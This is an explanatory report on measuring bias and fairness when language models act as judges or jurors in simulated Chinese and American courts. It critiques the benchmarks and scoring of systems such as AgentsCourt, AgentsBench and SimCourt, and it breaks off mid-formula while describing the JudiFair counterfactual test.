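# Bias and fairness when language models act as judges or jurors in simulated courts

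## How a simulated court works and what fairness can mean in it

A simulated court is an experiment in which a large language model (LLM) acts as a judge or juror. An LLM is a system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt. Researchers give the model a real or invented case and record its verdict or sentence. They then compare these decisions with one another, with those of real courts, or with the opinions of ordinary people. Whether the decisions are fair depends on which comparison is used, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

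In most of computer science, "LLM-as-a-judge" means a model that grades text written by other models, with no court involved, but some papers mix this sense with the courtroom one. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists courtroom simulations beside automatic graders, and *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase for models that sentence defendants. In this report, a *model judge* or *model juror* is an LLM that decides a court case in that role, not one that grades machine-written text.

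### From prompt to decision

A language model needs no special training to act as a judge. Researchers write a role, add a case file, specify the form of the answer, and send it all to a general-purpose LLM. Hu and colleagues, who tested 16 models on Chinese criminal cases, begin by instructing the model to ignore its identity as an AI and act as a judge proficient in Chinese law. If the file does not mention surrender or remorse, the model must assume there was none. It must give prison terms in months, stay within fifteen years for one crime and twenty-five for several, and explain nothing. After the case, the researchers request the crime, whether the defendant is guilty, and the type and length of punishment. The prompt also contains a sample answer, 180 months for an intentional homicide. Bare numbers like this are easy to collect and compare, but they don't show why the model gave them.

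A model juror usually has a persona too, a description of the person the LLM must speak as. One of the twelve personas in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) is a 28-year-old white woman, a law firm assistant in Chicago who has attended Black Lives Matter protests. Her political score is +3 on a scale from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal). The model receives the persona first, then the defendant's background, the evidence and, in half the runs, a statement from the defendant. It picks an offence from a list, or "not guilty", and justifies the choice in about 50 words. A second pass checks that the reasons match the verdict.

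*AgentsCourt* (He, Cao and colleagues, 2024) and most of the Chinese work take their case files from real judgments, which come with a real outcome to compare against. Wu objects that a judge wrote those documents after deciding the case, so the facts are already selected and phrased to fit the conclusion. A simulated defendant then has little left to argue and mostly apologises. Wu instead had an LLM write 500 cases and a practising lawyer check them. This restores the uncertainty of a trial, but none of the cases has a real verdict.

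The remaining setting is *temperature*, which controls randomness. An LLM writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word or word fragment and then picking one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one. At higher temperatures it picks less likely ones more often, so the same theft might get a prison sentence of ten months on one run and fourteen on the next. Hu and colleagues ran their main analysis at 0 and repeated it at 1, while Wu used 0.2 wherever the provider allowed it. Even at 0, a model may answer the same prompt differently on different days. So if the prison sentence changes when researchers change the defendant's gender, some of the difference may be noise. Researchers need many cases, or repeated runs of an unchanged file, to estimate how much.

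The setup described so far uses a single prompt and a single answer. A simulated court can instead use a group of *agents*, which are LLMs, often copies of the same one, that exchange messages over several steps. Each agent has its own role and task. In *SAMVAD* (2025), a simulation of Indian proceedings, prosecution and defence agents look up statutes and precedents and argue from them, and a judge agent writes instructions on the law. Several adjudicator agents then state in each round whether they lean towards guilty or not guilty or are undecided, and they read one another's reasons before the next round. *Agents on the Bench* (Jiang and Yang, 2024) does something similar for Chinese sentencing. In its worked example, three agents initially proposed 60, 48 and 54 months and settled on 54, while the real court had given 58. The average of the three initial proposals is also 54, so it is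 unclear what the discussion contributed in that case.

### The mixed bench and the jury

Chinese and American simulations measure different things, because the courts they imitate divide the work differently.

In China, a criminal case may come before a panel that mixes professional judges with *people's assessors*, who are lay members of the public. *China passes people's assessors law* (Hou, 2018) reports that an assessor has broadly the powers of a judge but cannot preside or hear a case alone. Assessors vote on both the facts and the law on a three-member bench, but only on the facts on a seven-member bench, according to China Justice Observer's *People's Assessor Law of China (2018)* (2021). Seven-member benches heard some 43,000 of the roughly 15 million cases in which assessors took part, or about one in 350, according to *China enlists 340,000 people's assessors, top court says*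 (Cao, 2026). On the usual three-member bench, assessors therefore have a full vote on the punishment.

Most of the uncertainty also lies in the punishment, because Chinese courts rarely acquit. They acquitted 4,772 defendants in the five years covered by the top court's 2023 report, while prosecutors charged 8,273,000 people. China Justice Observer's *Acquittal Rate Stands at 0.058% in China (2018- 2023)* (2023) takes its title from the resulting ratio. Caixin's *Why China's Plummeting Acquittal Rates Spook Entrepreneurs* (2026) gives 3,221 acquittals for 2021 to 2025, down 41.2% on the previous five years. Sentence length is a better test of a model than the verdict, because a model that always answered "guilty" would match nearly all of these verdicts.

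An American jury decides whether the defendant is guilty of each charge, and the judge alone decides the sentence, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York explains. The main exception is the death penalty, which a jury must decide on at a separate hearing. To convict, all the jurors, normally twelve in a criminal trial, must agree that the government has proved the charge beyond a reasonable doubt.

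Whether a simulation asks for a sentence or a verdict affects what bias it can detect. Sentence lengths can vary by small amounts, so they will show if a model adds even one month for a disfavoured group. A verdict is either guilty or not guilty, so a mild prejudice may never change it when the evidence is overwhelming. Mock-jury researchers therefore need cases where the verdict is in doubt. Wu deliberately wrote such cases, and only three of the 500 drew the same decision from every model juror in every condition. Wu also converted each verdict into a severity score from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (the most serious crimes), which recovers some of the detail that a yes-or-no verdict loses, but these points can't be converted into months.

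### What the simulation is for

Some researchers want a system that decides cases or advises those who do. For example, He and colleagues present AgentsCourt as a way to make judicial work more efficient. Others want to predict what a court will do, which is called legal judgment prediction. *LLM Agents in Law*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists this task separately from courtroom simulation, but one system can do both. Jiang and Yang's agents deliberate like a panel of judges, and they are tested on predicting the prison term, given the charge and the relevant statute.

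Model jurors mostly serve as stand-ins for people. American trial lawyers often rehearse a case before a focus group that resembles the likely jury, and Wu reports that some now rehearse before LLMs. Wu offers the work for that use and expressly not for automating judgment. (There is also a teaching use: Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agents System*, want to make mock trials available to students who have no tutor or classmates to stage one with.)

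These purposes are easy to confuse, but each has a different standard of success. An adviser to the court should disregard a thief's ethnicity. But if the local courts punish minority defendants more heavily, a model has to take ethnicity into account to predict their decisions well. Similarly, a model has to be prejudiced to imitate a prejudiced juror well. A simulation praised as "realistic" may therefore have biases that would make it a bad judge.

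### One theft, several kinds of fairness

An invented theft illustrates the differences. A man rides off on an electric scooter that a courier has left outside a restaurant. The police find him the next day, and a court sends him to prison for 12 months. Researchers have a hundred files like this one, each with a 12-month sentence imposed by the court. They run a *counterfactual test*, in which they give the model every file twice, once with a defendant from the ethnic majority and once with a defendant from a minority, changing nothing else. Ethnicity is here an *extra-legal factor*, a fact that by law should not affect the outcome. The results for five imaginary model judges are as follows.

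| Model judge | Majority defendant (months) | Minority defendant (months) | Average distance from real sentence | Files in which the sentence changes | Average extra months for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 18 | 0% | 0 |
| C | 11 | 13 | 1 | 100% | 2 |
| D | 11 in half the files, 13 in the rest | 13 where the majority version got 11, and 11 where it got 13 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
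| E | 12 | 6 in half the files, 18 in the rest | 3 | 100% | 0 |

*Outcome agreement* is how closely a model's decisions match those of real courts in the same cases. Judges C and D differ from the real courts by one month, which would be excellent in any actual experiment. Yet both change the sentence in every file when only ethnicity changes. A model's *inconsistency* is how often its decision changes in this way, in either direction.

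Judge C shows *directional bias*, a systematic shift for or against one group, because it adds two months for the minority defendant every time. Judge D's two-month gaps fall on each group equally often, so they cancel out and produce no directional bias. But an individual thief still serves two extra months for a reason the law does not allow, so Hu and colleagues treat inconsistency as a problem even when it does not add up to bias.

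Judge B treats everyone alike and gives everyone two and a half times the real sentence. This is an *outcome lean*, an overall tendency to be harsh or lenient, or to convict or acquit, whoever the defendant is. No counterfactual test can detect it, because the outcome is the same in both versions of the case. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models they tested were in general several times harsher than the courts. The models missed the real sentences by about 65 months on average, with a mean percentage error of 219%. A sentence cannot fall short of the real one by more than 100%, so an average that high must come from large overshoots. The 180-month sample answer in the prompt might have pushed the figures up, and running the same files with a shorter sample answer would help to test that.

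Judge E illustrates *imbalanced inaccuracy*, where a model's predictions are further from the real sentences for one group than for another. It gives majority defendants the same sentences the court gave, but its sentences for minority defendants are either 50% too short or 50% too long. These errors cancel out, so the average shift is zero. Conversely, Judge C is biased but equally inaccurate for both groups, because its sentences are one month too short for one group and one month too long for the other.

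Outcome agreement is the only test that uses real court decisions, but a benchmark that scored only agreement could rank a biased judge first. Suppose instead that the real courts had given 11 months to majority defendants and 13 to minority defendants for the same theft. On the original files, the biased Judge C would match every sentence, while Judge A, whose sentences do not depend on ethnicity, would be off by a month each time.

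*Fidelity* is how closely model jurors' judgments match those of real people with the same traits. Suppose researchers show the scooter files to members of the public and ask what sentence seems right, and shopkeepers say 16 months on average while students say 8. A model that answers 16 with a shopkeeper's persona and 8 with a student's has high fidelity. Judge A, flawless in the table, would have low fidelity if it still answered 12 for every persona. If the shopkeepers add two months for a minority thief, a high-fidelity model must add them too.

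Checking whether personas resemble the people they describe requires real people with the same traits, who are harder to find than personas are to create. Wu compared model jurors with 12 lay Americans on 25 cases and does not present the 12 as a representative sample. Nearly all of them placed themselves near the political centre, so the comparison could not show whether strongly conservative or strongly liberal personas resemble real people with those views.

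A model judge may also be swayed by how well the advocates argue. If the scooter thief gets 8 months with a skilled lawyer and 12 with a clumsy one on identical facts, the judge shows *persuadability*, a tendency to side with the better advocate whatever the merits of the case. A test that varies only the defendant's ethnicity would not detect this tendency.

### When an irrelevant fact becomes relevant

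Every test of equal treatment requires first deciding which facts should not affect the outcome, and those facts vary with the charge. Whether the scooter thief is a farmer or a factory worker has no bearing on the theft, but in a bribery case occupation can be an element of the offence. Under Article 385 of the Chinese Criminal Law, which Jiang and Yang quote in their worked example, the crime of accepting bribes requires a state functionary. If the land-office official in that example were a farmer instead, this offence might no longer apply. A model that then acquitted him of it would have applied the statute correctly, but a careless counterfactual test would record the changed verdict as unfair.

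Hu and colleagues deal with this by excluding bribery, embezzlement and other crimes of office when they vary the defendant's occupation or education. When they vary age, they exclude defendants under 18 or over 75, for whom Chinese criminal law has special rules.

The level of the court that hears the case is harder to classify. Hu and colleagues vary it too and count it as extra-legal, but they note that higher courts typically handle more serious cases. A model told that a high court is trying a scooter theft might reasonably infer that the case is more serious than the file shows. That inference is useful if the task is to predict the sentence, but if the task is to decide the case on the facts given, the thief should get the same 12 months whatever the level of the court.

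## What AgentsCourt and Agents on the Bench measure

AgentsCourt and Agents on the Bench are two systems from 2024 in which several LLM agents decide Chinese cases together. Both papers evaluate their systems mainly by outcome agreement. They use the word "fair", but neither paper includes a counterfactual test or reports results separately for different groups of defendants. The scores therefore don't show whether the systems treat people equally, and they are hard to interpret even as measures of agreement.

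### How AgentsCourt reaches a judgment

AgentsCourt, by He and colleagues, follows the order of events in a trial. The system receives material from a real judgment: the facts as the court found them, the indictment or complaint, and the recorded positions of the two sides. The model judge therefore has to decide only which statutes apply and what follows from them, not what happened.

The first step is a debate. A judge agent opens the session and reads out the facts and the defendant's background, which can include earlier convictions. Two other agents then argue, one for the plaintiff or prosecution and one for the defendant. Most Chinese judgments record only the parties' main points in court, so the agents start from those and invent the rest of the exchange. In a sample case about a pair of snatched gold earrings, the defendant agent admits the act, calls it an impulse and asks for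 leniency. The prosecution agent replies that the defendant has been to prison before.

In the second step, an agent acting as the judge's assistant searches a library of about 9,000 laws and regulations, 29,000 journal articles and 6.5 million judgments from 2017 to 2022. A keyword search picks out 100 documents, and a second program ranks them by similarity of meaning. The closest one serves as the precedent, and the five closest supply a list of statutes. The ranking raised the share of cases in which the top match concerned the same type of offence or dispute from 62% with keywords alone to 85%.

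In AgentsCourt, the assistant also searches the web, partly to find out what the public thinks of the case, so that the judge can understand the social impact of the decision. But many people would want a judge to resist public anger, and the experiments don't test whether hostile coverage leads to longer sentences.

In the last step, the judge agent drafts a judgment from the facts and the debate alone, then revises it using the precedent, the statutes and the web results.

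### Scores on SimuCourt

To test the system, He and colleagues compiled SimuCourt, a benchmark of 420 judgments from China's official online database. The judgments are split equally among criminal cases, civil cases and administrative cases (disputes between individuals and government agencies), and come from both first-instance and appeal courts. Most came out after April 2023, the official cutoff for the tested models' training data, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers.

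AgentsCourt scores the statutes a model cites by strict matching against those the court cited. Suppose the court cited four articles and the model cites three, two of which the court also cited. Two thirds of the model's citations are correct (its *precision*), and it has found half of the court's articles (its *recall*). The F1 score combines the two into one number between 0 and 1, here 0.57. For criminal cases, the paper also counts how often the model gets the charge, the prison term and the fine right. Civil and administrative rulings are harder to compare, so GPT-4 counts how many points of the real ruling appear in the generated one.

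| Measure | GPT-4, first instance | AgentsCourt, first instance | GPT-4, appeal | AgentsCourt, appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes (F1) | 0.136 | 0.203 | 0.228 | 0.277 |
| Civil and administrative rulings (F1) | 0.465 | 0.507 | 0.409 | 0.456 |
| Charge (accuracy) | 0.875 | 0.887 | 0.800 | 0.833 |
| Prison term (accuracy) | 0.287 | 0.337 | 0.183 | 0.200 |
| Fine (accuracy) | 0.462 | 0.500 | 0.533 | 0.583 |

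AgentsCourt is ahead on every line, but some of the leads are tiny. Nearly all the criminal scores are multiples of 1/80 at first instance and of 1/60 on appeal, which suggests that the 140 criminal cases consist of 80 first-instance cases and 60 appeals. If so, AgentsCourt named the right charge in 71 first-instance cases and GPT-4 in 70. AgentsCourt got the prison term right in 27 first-instance cases and 12 appeals, compared with 23 and 11 for GPT-4. A difference of one case could easily be due to chance, and a difference of four out of 80 may be too.

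The comparison with GPT-4 also understates the effect of the debate and the search, because AgentsCourt runs on the weaker GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 alone scored 0.117 on statutes and 0.253 on prison terms at first instance. AgentsCourt's headline gains of 8.6% and 9.1% on statutes are percentage-point differences from GPT-3.5 alone. Its lead over GPT-4 on statutes is 6.7 points at first instance and 4.9 on appeal.

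Both systems are poor at citing the law. Even AgentsCourt finds fewer than one in five of the statutes that first-instance courts cited. Its F1 score is 0.343 in criminal cases and 0.067 in civil cases, which He and colleagues suspect involve more complex issues. Strict matching may partly explain the low scores, because a model gets no credit for citing Article 67 when the court cited the first section of that article.

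He and colleagues also reran the first-instance test with one component removed at a time. Prison-term accuracy fell from 0.337 to 0.300 without the debate, 0.312 without the legal library and 0.325 without the web search. In a benchmark of this size, those drops amount to three, two and one cases, respectively. Removing the library had the biggest effect on the statute score, which fell from 0.203 to 0.145.

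The appeal results are harder to interpret because an appeal court reviews an existing judgment, so a model could do well by repeating the lower court's sentence whenever the appeal looks weak. The AgentsCourt paper doesn't report how often the original sentence stood, so its 20% on prison terms may be better or worse than that strategy would score. On charges in appeal cases, LaWGPT, a small model trained on Chinese legal texts, scored slightly higher than AgentsCourt (0.850 against 0.833).

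Prison-term accuracy is also a blunt measure because it seems to require an exact match, since He and colleagues state no margin of error. If the correct term is 12 months, an answer of 13 would then count as wrong, just as an answer of 120 would. So an accuracy of 34% doesn't show whether a system is usually close or often wildly wrong.

### How Agents on the Bench reaches a sentence

Jiang and Yang's system, AgentsBench, has a narrower task. The charge and the statute are already settled, and the agents only set the prison term. Jiang and Yang chose this task because it leaves judges the most discretion. For a less serious intentional homicide, for example, Chinese law allows a sentence of three to ten years.

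The process has four stages. In the first, the program forms a bench, with a professional judge presiding and lay judges drawn at random from a pool of characters. The journal version, *AgentsBench* (Jiang and Yang, 2025), adds that prompts give the lay judges different occupations, ages and personalities. The lay judges' prompts stress ethical and social concerns, while the professional judges' prompts stress legal rules and principles. All the agents on a bench run on the same LLM.

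In the second stage, each agent independently proposes a sentence and gives reasons. Jiang and Yang write this as s = A(C, P), where C is the case file and P is the judge agent's personal background. The formula has no separate term for the defendant's traits, so they enter only if the case file mentions them.

The agents then deliberate by reading one another's arguments, and each may change its sentence or defend it. After every round, the presiding judge agent reads the positions and decides whether the bench agrees, without a numerical rule such as "within three months of one another". If the bench does not agree, another round begins, up to a fixed maximum.

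In the final stage, the presiding judge confirms the agreed sentence or, if the disagreement persists, weighs the arguments and chooses a sentence. The presiding judge also leads the discussion and decides when to stop it, so it has more power than its colleagues. In a real Chinese court, the lay members of the bench would have a vote.

Jiang and Yang compared this process with three simpler prompts. The standard prompt asks only for the prison term. The second tells the model to think step by step. The third asks for a *legal syllogism*, in which the model states the rule, applies it to the facts and draws the conclusion.

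| Method | Qwen-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 74.22 | 75.13 | 80.98 |
| Step by step | 73.32 | 76.45 | 79.76 |
| Legal syllogism | 72.82 | 74.72 | 80.28 |
| AgentsBench | 78.25 | 80.81 | 86.33 |

Each model scores four to six points higher with the bench than with the standard prompt, which brings GPT-3.5 almost level with plain GPT-4. Asking a single model to reason usually lowers its score slightly. Jiang and Yang suggest that more logic doesn't help because legal logic doesn't fully determine the length of a sentence. The meaning of these scores depends on a formula that both versions of the paper print incorrectly, and the scores are not percentages of correct sentences.

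### The log-distance score

The 500 test cases come from LawBench, a collection of 20 legal tasks in Chinese. Fei, Shen and colleagues (2023) took them from CAIL2018, a large dataset of real criminal judgments, and removed cases with death or life sentences, which have no length in months. They made two versions of the prison-term task. Both versions give the model the facts, the charge and the number of the statute, and the one Jiang and Yang used also gives the statute's full text.

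LawBench scores the answers by *normalised log-distance*, which gives partial credit for near misses and measures errors in proportion to the sentence. An extra six months is a serious error if the correct sentence is six months, but a small one if it is ten years. Logarithms make the error proportional because the difference between the logarithms of two numbers depends only on their ratio.

*LawBench* describes the score as the logarithm of the difference between the predicted and actual sentences, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Jiang and Yang calculate it as the logarithm of the gap in months plus one, divided by the logarithm of the largest possible gap plus one. A perfect prediction therefore scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1, yet they treat high scores as good in their table. The journal version, published eight months later, has the same formula and scores.

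*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) writes out the calculation that LawBench's official program performs:

score = 1 − |log(predicted months + 1) − log(real months + 1)| / log 216

The formula takes the difference between two logarithms, not the logarithm of a difference. Because it begins with "1 −", higher scores are better. An answer with no readable prison term scores 0. The program averages the scores over all cases.

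Suppose a court imposed 36 months and the model predicted 24, a third less. The natural logarithm of 37 is 3.61 and that of 25 is 3.22, so the difference is 0.39. Dividing by 5.38, the logarithm of 216, gives 0.073, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.927, or 92.7%.

Jiang and Yang probably used this official calculation rather than the formula they printed. If their only mistake had been to leave out the "1 −", an average of 86.33 would mean that GPT-4's bench typically missed the real sentence by about one month. That is hard to believe, because GPT-4 got fewer than a third of prison terms right in He and colleagues' test. The corrected formula also doesn't fit Jiang and Yang's own showcase example, a bribery and fraud case in which the bench gave 54 months and the court 58. They call this very close, but the corrected formula would score it at only about 70%, well below the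 system's average. The official calculation scores it at 98.7%.

Under the official formula, a high average score can still reflect large errors. A score of 80.98 means that the prediction was typically too high or too low by a factor of about 2.8, and a score of 86.33 by a factor of about 2.1. If the real sentence was 36 months, a model would score about 86% by predicting either 17 months or 76. Halving the typical error from a factor of four to a factor of two would add only about 13 points. The GPT-4 bench is therefore a real improvement on GPT-4, but both still make large errors. Neither version of the paper reports what a model would score by giving everyone the same sentence, say 12 months, which would be a useful baseline.

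How the program extracts the sentence length from an answer can also affect the score. According to *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, it takes the first length given in months and looks for years only if it finds no months. Read literally, that rule turns "three years and six months" into six months. Longer answers contain more numbers, such as the statutory minimum and maximum, so the program has more chances to pick the wrong one. Some of the losses from step-by-step reasoning might be such extraction errors. Jiang and Yang describe a similar extraction step but don't report how often it failed.

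### Why a high score can hide a bias

The log-distance score measures the size of an error but not its direction, so a model that doubles a sentence gets practically the same score as one that halves it. When the errors are equal in months, the scores differ slightly, because 12 months too few is a larger proportional error than 12 months too many.

Suppose a court sentenced equal numbers of men and women to 36 months each for similar thefts. One model gives every man 48 months and every woman 24. A second does the reverse. A third gives 48 months to a randomly chosen half of the men and half of the women, and 24 to everyone else. A 48-month sentence scores 94.8% and a 24-month sentence scores 92.7%, so all three models average 93.7%. They would rank equally, although the first two have strong directional biases, in opposite directions, and the third has none.

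Separate averages for men and women would only partly solve the problem. They could show that a model is less accurate for one sex, but here they are only two points apart, although the sentences are two years apart. Researchers would have to report *signed* errors, which keep the plus or minus. In the first model, these errors average +12 months for men and −12 months for women, which makes the bias obvious.

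Even signed errors would not reveal a bias that the model shares with the real courts, so researchers would still need a counterfactual test to detect it. SimuCourt and the LawBench task could both supply case files for that test.

### What the claims of fairness rest on

AgentsCourt makes the more modest claim, that the judgments in SimuCourt are fair because the selection favored cases that no appeal court had overturned. This claim is about the reference judgments used to score the model, not the model. It is also a weak guarantee of fairness, since a biased sentence survives if nobody appeals or the appeal court shares the bias.

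They also replaced the names of people, places and institutions with generic terms. This protects privacy, and it may remove clues to ethnicity or region that could sway a model. But the benchmark then can't measure how a model would react to those clues in an ordinary court file. The files still have a field for the defendant's background, so other traits may remain visible.

Jiang and Yang go further, concluding that AgentsBench improves fairness as well as accuracy, and they repeat this in the abstract of the journal version. They support the accuracy claim with log-distance scores. For the fairness claim, they rely on the design of the bench, the theory that a mixed panel reduces individual bias, and a human evaluation.

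In that evaluation, three legal professionals reviewed a random sample of 100 outputs. They marked each one true or false for *legality* (whether it complies with the statutes and legal theory), *logicality* (whether its arguments are coherent) and *morality* (whether it properly considers moral, ethical and social factors). GPT-4's results were as follows.

| Method | Legality | Logicality | Morality |
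|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 54.1% | 57.3% | 51.5% |
| Legal syllogism | 56.8% | 56.6% | 52.2% |
| AgentsBench | 56.5% | 58.2% | 76.2% |

The raters found that more than four in ten of the bench's decisions failed to comply with the law, even though the prompt contained the relevant statute. The three methods scored within a few points of one another on legality and logicality, which is too small a difference to distinguish them in a sample of 100.

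Only morality shows a large difference, and the prompts probably explain much of it. Jiang and Yang instructed the lay judges to discuss ethical and social concerns, and the raters then checked whether the output considered ethical and social factors. A single model given the same instruction might have scored as well. The raters may also have recognised the method from the transcript, since only one method produces a discussion among judges. Jiang and Yang don't mention any attempt to hide the method from the raters.

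A bench could get a high morality score and still treat defendants unequally. For example, it could discuss remorse, deterrence and public trust in every case but give farmers longer sentences than office workers. Raters who read one output at a time could not notice this, because each decision might look reasonable by itself.

Jiang and Yang measured agreement between the raters with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, but neither version reports the value. It is also unclear whether the sample had 100 outputs for each method or 100 in total. If three people had each rated 100 outputs per method, the averages would be multiples of a third of a percentage point, so figures such as 56.5% and 76.2% would be impossible. Some ratings may be missing, or the samples may have differed in size.

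The random choice of lay judges could have supported a different fairness test, one that compares the sentences different benches give the same defendant. If one bench gives 40 months and another gives 60, the sentence depends on which lay judges were chosen. Jiang and Yang say their system could help to study the effect of a bench's composition, but they report no results on it.

### How researchers test the later systems

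GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Qwen-7B are now several generations old, so the 2024 scores are of historical interest. Newer simulations use stronger models and cover more of the legal process. They also come with new tests, most of which measure either agreement on outcomes or how well the agents perform in court.

SimCourt, which Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, simulates a Chinese criminal trial in five stages, from the opening formalities to the defendant's final statement. The agents play a judge, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer, a defendant and a stenographer. The 2025 preprint, *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System*, describes two sets of tests.

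The first set compares sentences in 200 cases, five for each of 40 common charges. *Relative error* is the gap between the predicted and real prison terms, divided by the real term. The *hit rate* is the share of predictions that fall in the same statutory range as the real sentence. Zhang and colleagues also reran AgentsCourt and another system, AgentCourt, on DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model they used for SimCourt, and gave all three systems the same search tools.

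| System, all on DeepSeek-V3 | Relative error, prison term (lower is better) | Hit rate (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.445 | 0.850 |
| AgentCourt | 0.464 | 0.865 |
| AgentsCourt | 0.602 | 0.875 |
| SimCourt | 0.350 | 0.880 |

AgentsCourt had a higher relative error than the plain model. Its simulated debate seems to have pushed some sentences far from the real ones, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that a shallow debate between unskilled agents can confuse the judge. This contradicts the 2024 finding that AgentsCourt improves predictions of prison terms, although AgentsCourt still improved the hit rate and was much better at predicting probation (70% right, against 47% for the plain model). Readers should treat the result with some caution because it comes from the builders of a rival system. Still, it suggests that whether a simulated debate helps depends on the underlying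 model and the measure.

Neither measure would reveal a bias. If the real sentence is 36 months, predictions of 24 and 48 months have the same relative error, one third. The hit rate allows even larger differences. If the statutory range is three to ten years, a model could give one group four years and another nine, and every prediction would count as a hit.

The second set of tests concerns conduct. Zhang and colleagues took recordings of 20 real trials, simulated the same cases and asked three legal experts to compare the transcripts without being told which were real. The experts judged 30 aspects, some of which appear to concern fairness. On "neutrality and procedural control" they preferred the simulated judge in 85% of cases and the human judge in 5%. On "impartial verbal interventions" the figures were 65% and 10%. The remaining cases were draws.

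The scoring behind these numbers favours clear winners. Zhang and colleagues dropped all "draw" votes before counting, so one vote for the simulation beat two votes for a draw. The experts may also have guessed which transcript was real, because people in a courtroom speak less tidily than an LLM writes. And a judge can be polite and even-handed in manner but still give unequal sentences. In one simulated trial, the prosecutor asked leading questions, and Zhang and colleagues fault the simulated judge for failing to apply basic principles of legality control.

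*AgentCourt* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024), which is separate from the similarly named AgentsCourt, simulates civil trials to train better lawyer agents. Two lawyer agents argue 1,000 cases based on real disputes in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. After each trial, they write notes on the statutes, the arguments that worked and the case itself, which they consult in later trials. The underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, stays the same.

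The accompanying benchmark, CourtBench, has 124 multiple-choice questions about the best response at a given moment in a trial. GPT-4o-mini answered 52% correctly without the notes and 65% with them, close to the larger GPT-4o's 66%. ChatLaw-33B, a specialised legal model, got only one question right, which is far worse than guessing. Chen and colleagues report that it often failed to produce a valid answer. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the first drafts of the questions, which senior lawyers revised, so the test may favour that model.

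CourtBench tests the skill of the lawyers and not the judge, but one of Chen and colleagues' examples bears on the judge as well. In a shipping dispute, they had the trained lawyer represent each side in turn against an untrained one. It won 27,509.40 US dollars in compensation and costs for the plaintiff, and it defeated every claim when it represented the defendant. Chen and colleagues present this as proof of the lawyer's all-round ability. For the parties it is alarming, because the same dispute had opposite outcomes depending on who had the better lawyer. This looks like persuadability in the judge, although a single case can't show how common it is. Chen and colleagues say the system is for training and research and should not make real legal decisions.

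*LEGALWORLD* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these simulations, follows a civil dispute from the first meeting with a lawyer to the judgment on appeal. It is built from 75,309 disputes, each with both a first-instance and an appeal judgment. Each stage uses the documents from the one before, so a badly drafted complaint can harm the client at trial. Its benchmark, LongJud-Bench, again scores the lawyer agent.

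To check that the simulation is realistic, Zuo and colleagues collected 18,992 ratings from 217 people with a legal background. On a ten-point scale, the average ratings were 8.96 for following legal procedure and 8.98 for playing the roles consistently. The judge agents received 8.93 for staying in role. A judge agent could earn that score by sounding like a judge and keeping to the judge's part in the trial, even if its rulings tended to favor one party.

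Unlike the two systems from 2024, LegalWorld varies the clients who come to court. Each has a high, medium or low level of legal knowledge, openness, emotional stability and storytelling skill, which makes 81 possible combinations. Zuo and colleagues use these personas to make the clients behave more like ordinary litigants. The personas could also support a counterfactual test that runs the same dispute with a calm, articulate client and again with a nervous, confused one, keeps the evidence fixed, and compares the judgments.

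## Do model judges change the sentence when only an irrelevant fact changes?

Hu and colleagues ran a counterfactual test, which the AgentsCourt and AgentsBench papers lack. All 15 models in their main analysis changed some sentences when only an extra-legal factor changed, and 14 showed more directional bias than chance would explain. However, most average shifts are only a few per cent, and some patterns that Hu and colleagues describe do not match their own tables.

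### How JudiFair changes one fact

The test uses JudiFair, a dataset built from 1,100 Chinese judgments. These come from LEEC, a larger collection in which more than 40 legal experts had marked facts that might influence sentencing, along with the passage that reveals each fact. Hu and colleagues call such a passage a *trigger sentence*. JudiFair covers 65 factors with 161 possible values in total. For example, the defendant's gender can be male, female or non-binary. The dataset has one version of each judgment for each value, or 177,100 versions in all.

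To produce the versions, a program searches each judgment for the trigger sentence. If it finds no exact match, an LLM looks for a passage with the same meaning, and experts review the result. For each version, the program then inserts a standard sentence stating the value, such as "Defendant is male" or "Defendant is female", and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The model receives each version in a separate query, so it cannot compare versions and even out its answers.

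Many of the factors, such as the judge's savings or anyone's sexual orientation, rarely appear in real Chinese judgments, so the prompt states them as facts. If a stated fact contradicts something else in the file, the model must treat the stated fact as true. For instance, a version set in spring includes an instruction to disregard any later mention of another date.

This method isolates one fact, but it makes the case file odd. A reader may wonder why a theft file mentions that the judge has a million yuan in the bank, and a model may treat the detail as a hint. The test therefore measures how models react when a trait is stated bluntly. They may react differently to a name or an occupation mentioned in passing.

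Hu and colleagues also removed cases in which the factor matters by law. In addition to excluding crimes of office and very young or old defendants, they dropped cases with victims under 18 or over 60 when they varied the victim's age, because Chinese sentencing guidance takes such ages into account. The 177,100 total counts every judgment paired with every value, so the analysis must have used somewhat fewer versions.

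Of the 65 factors, 25 concern the crime, the defendant or the victim, and the other 40 concern procedure. The procedural factors include the level of the court, whether the trial was broadcast online, whether the defendant asked for a judge to step aside, and the traits of the judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer. Hu and colleagues include them partly because human judges react to them. They cite research suggesting that judges see people without a lawyer as less competent, and that television changed how judges behaved on Brazil's supreme court. A model might also have learned from its training data to link higher courts with longer sentences.

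### Three measures

Inconsistency is a weighted average over all the factors:

inconsistency = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₆₅p₆₅) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₆₅)

Here p is the share of cases in which changing a factor changes the model's answer, and w is the number of usable cases for that factor. Suppose changing the defendant's gender alters 20% of 1,100 sentences, and changing the defendant's education alters 10% of 900. The inconsistency over these two factors is (220 + 90) / 2,000, or 15.5%.

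To measure directional bias, Hu and colleagues use a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity shifts when another changes:

ln(months + 1) = γ + α × (changed fact) + (constant for this case) + random error

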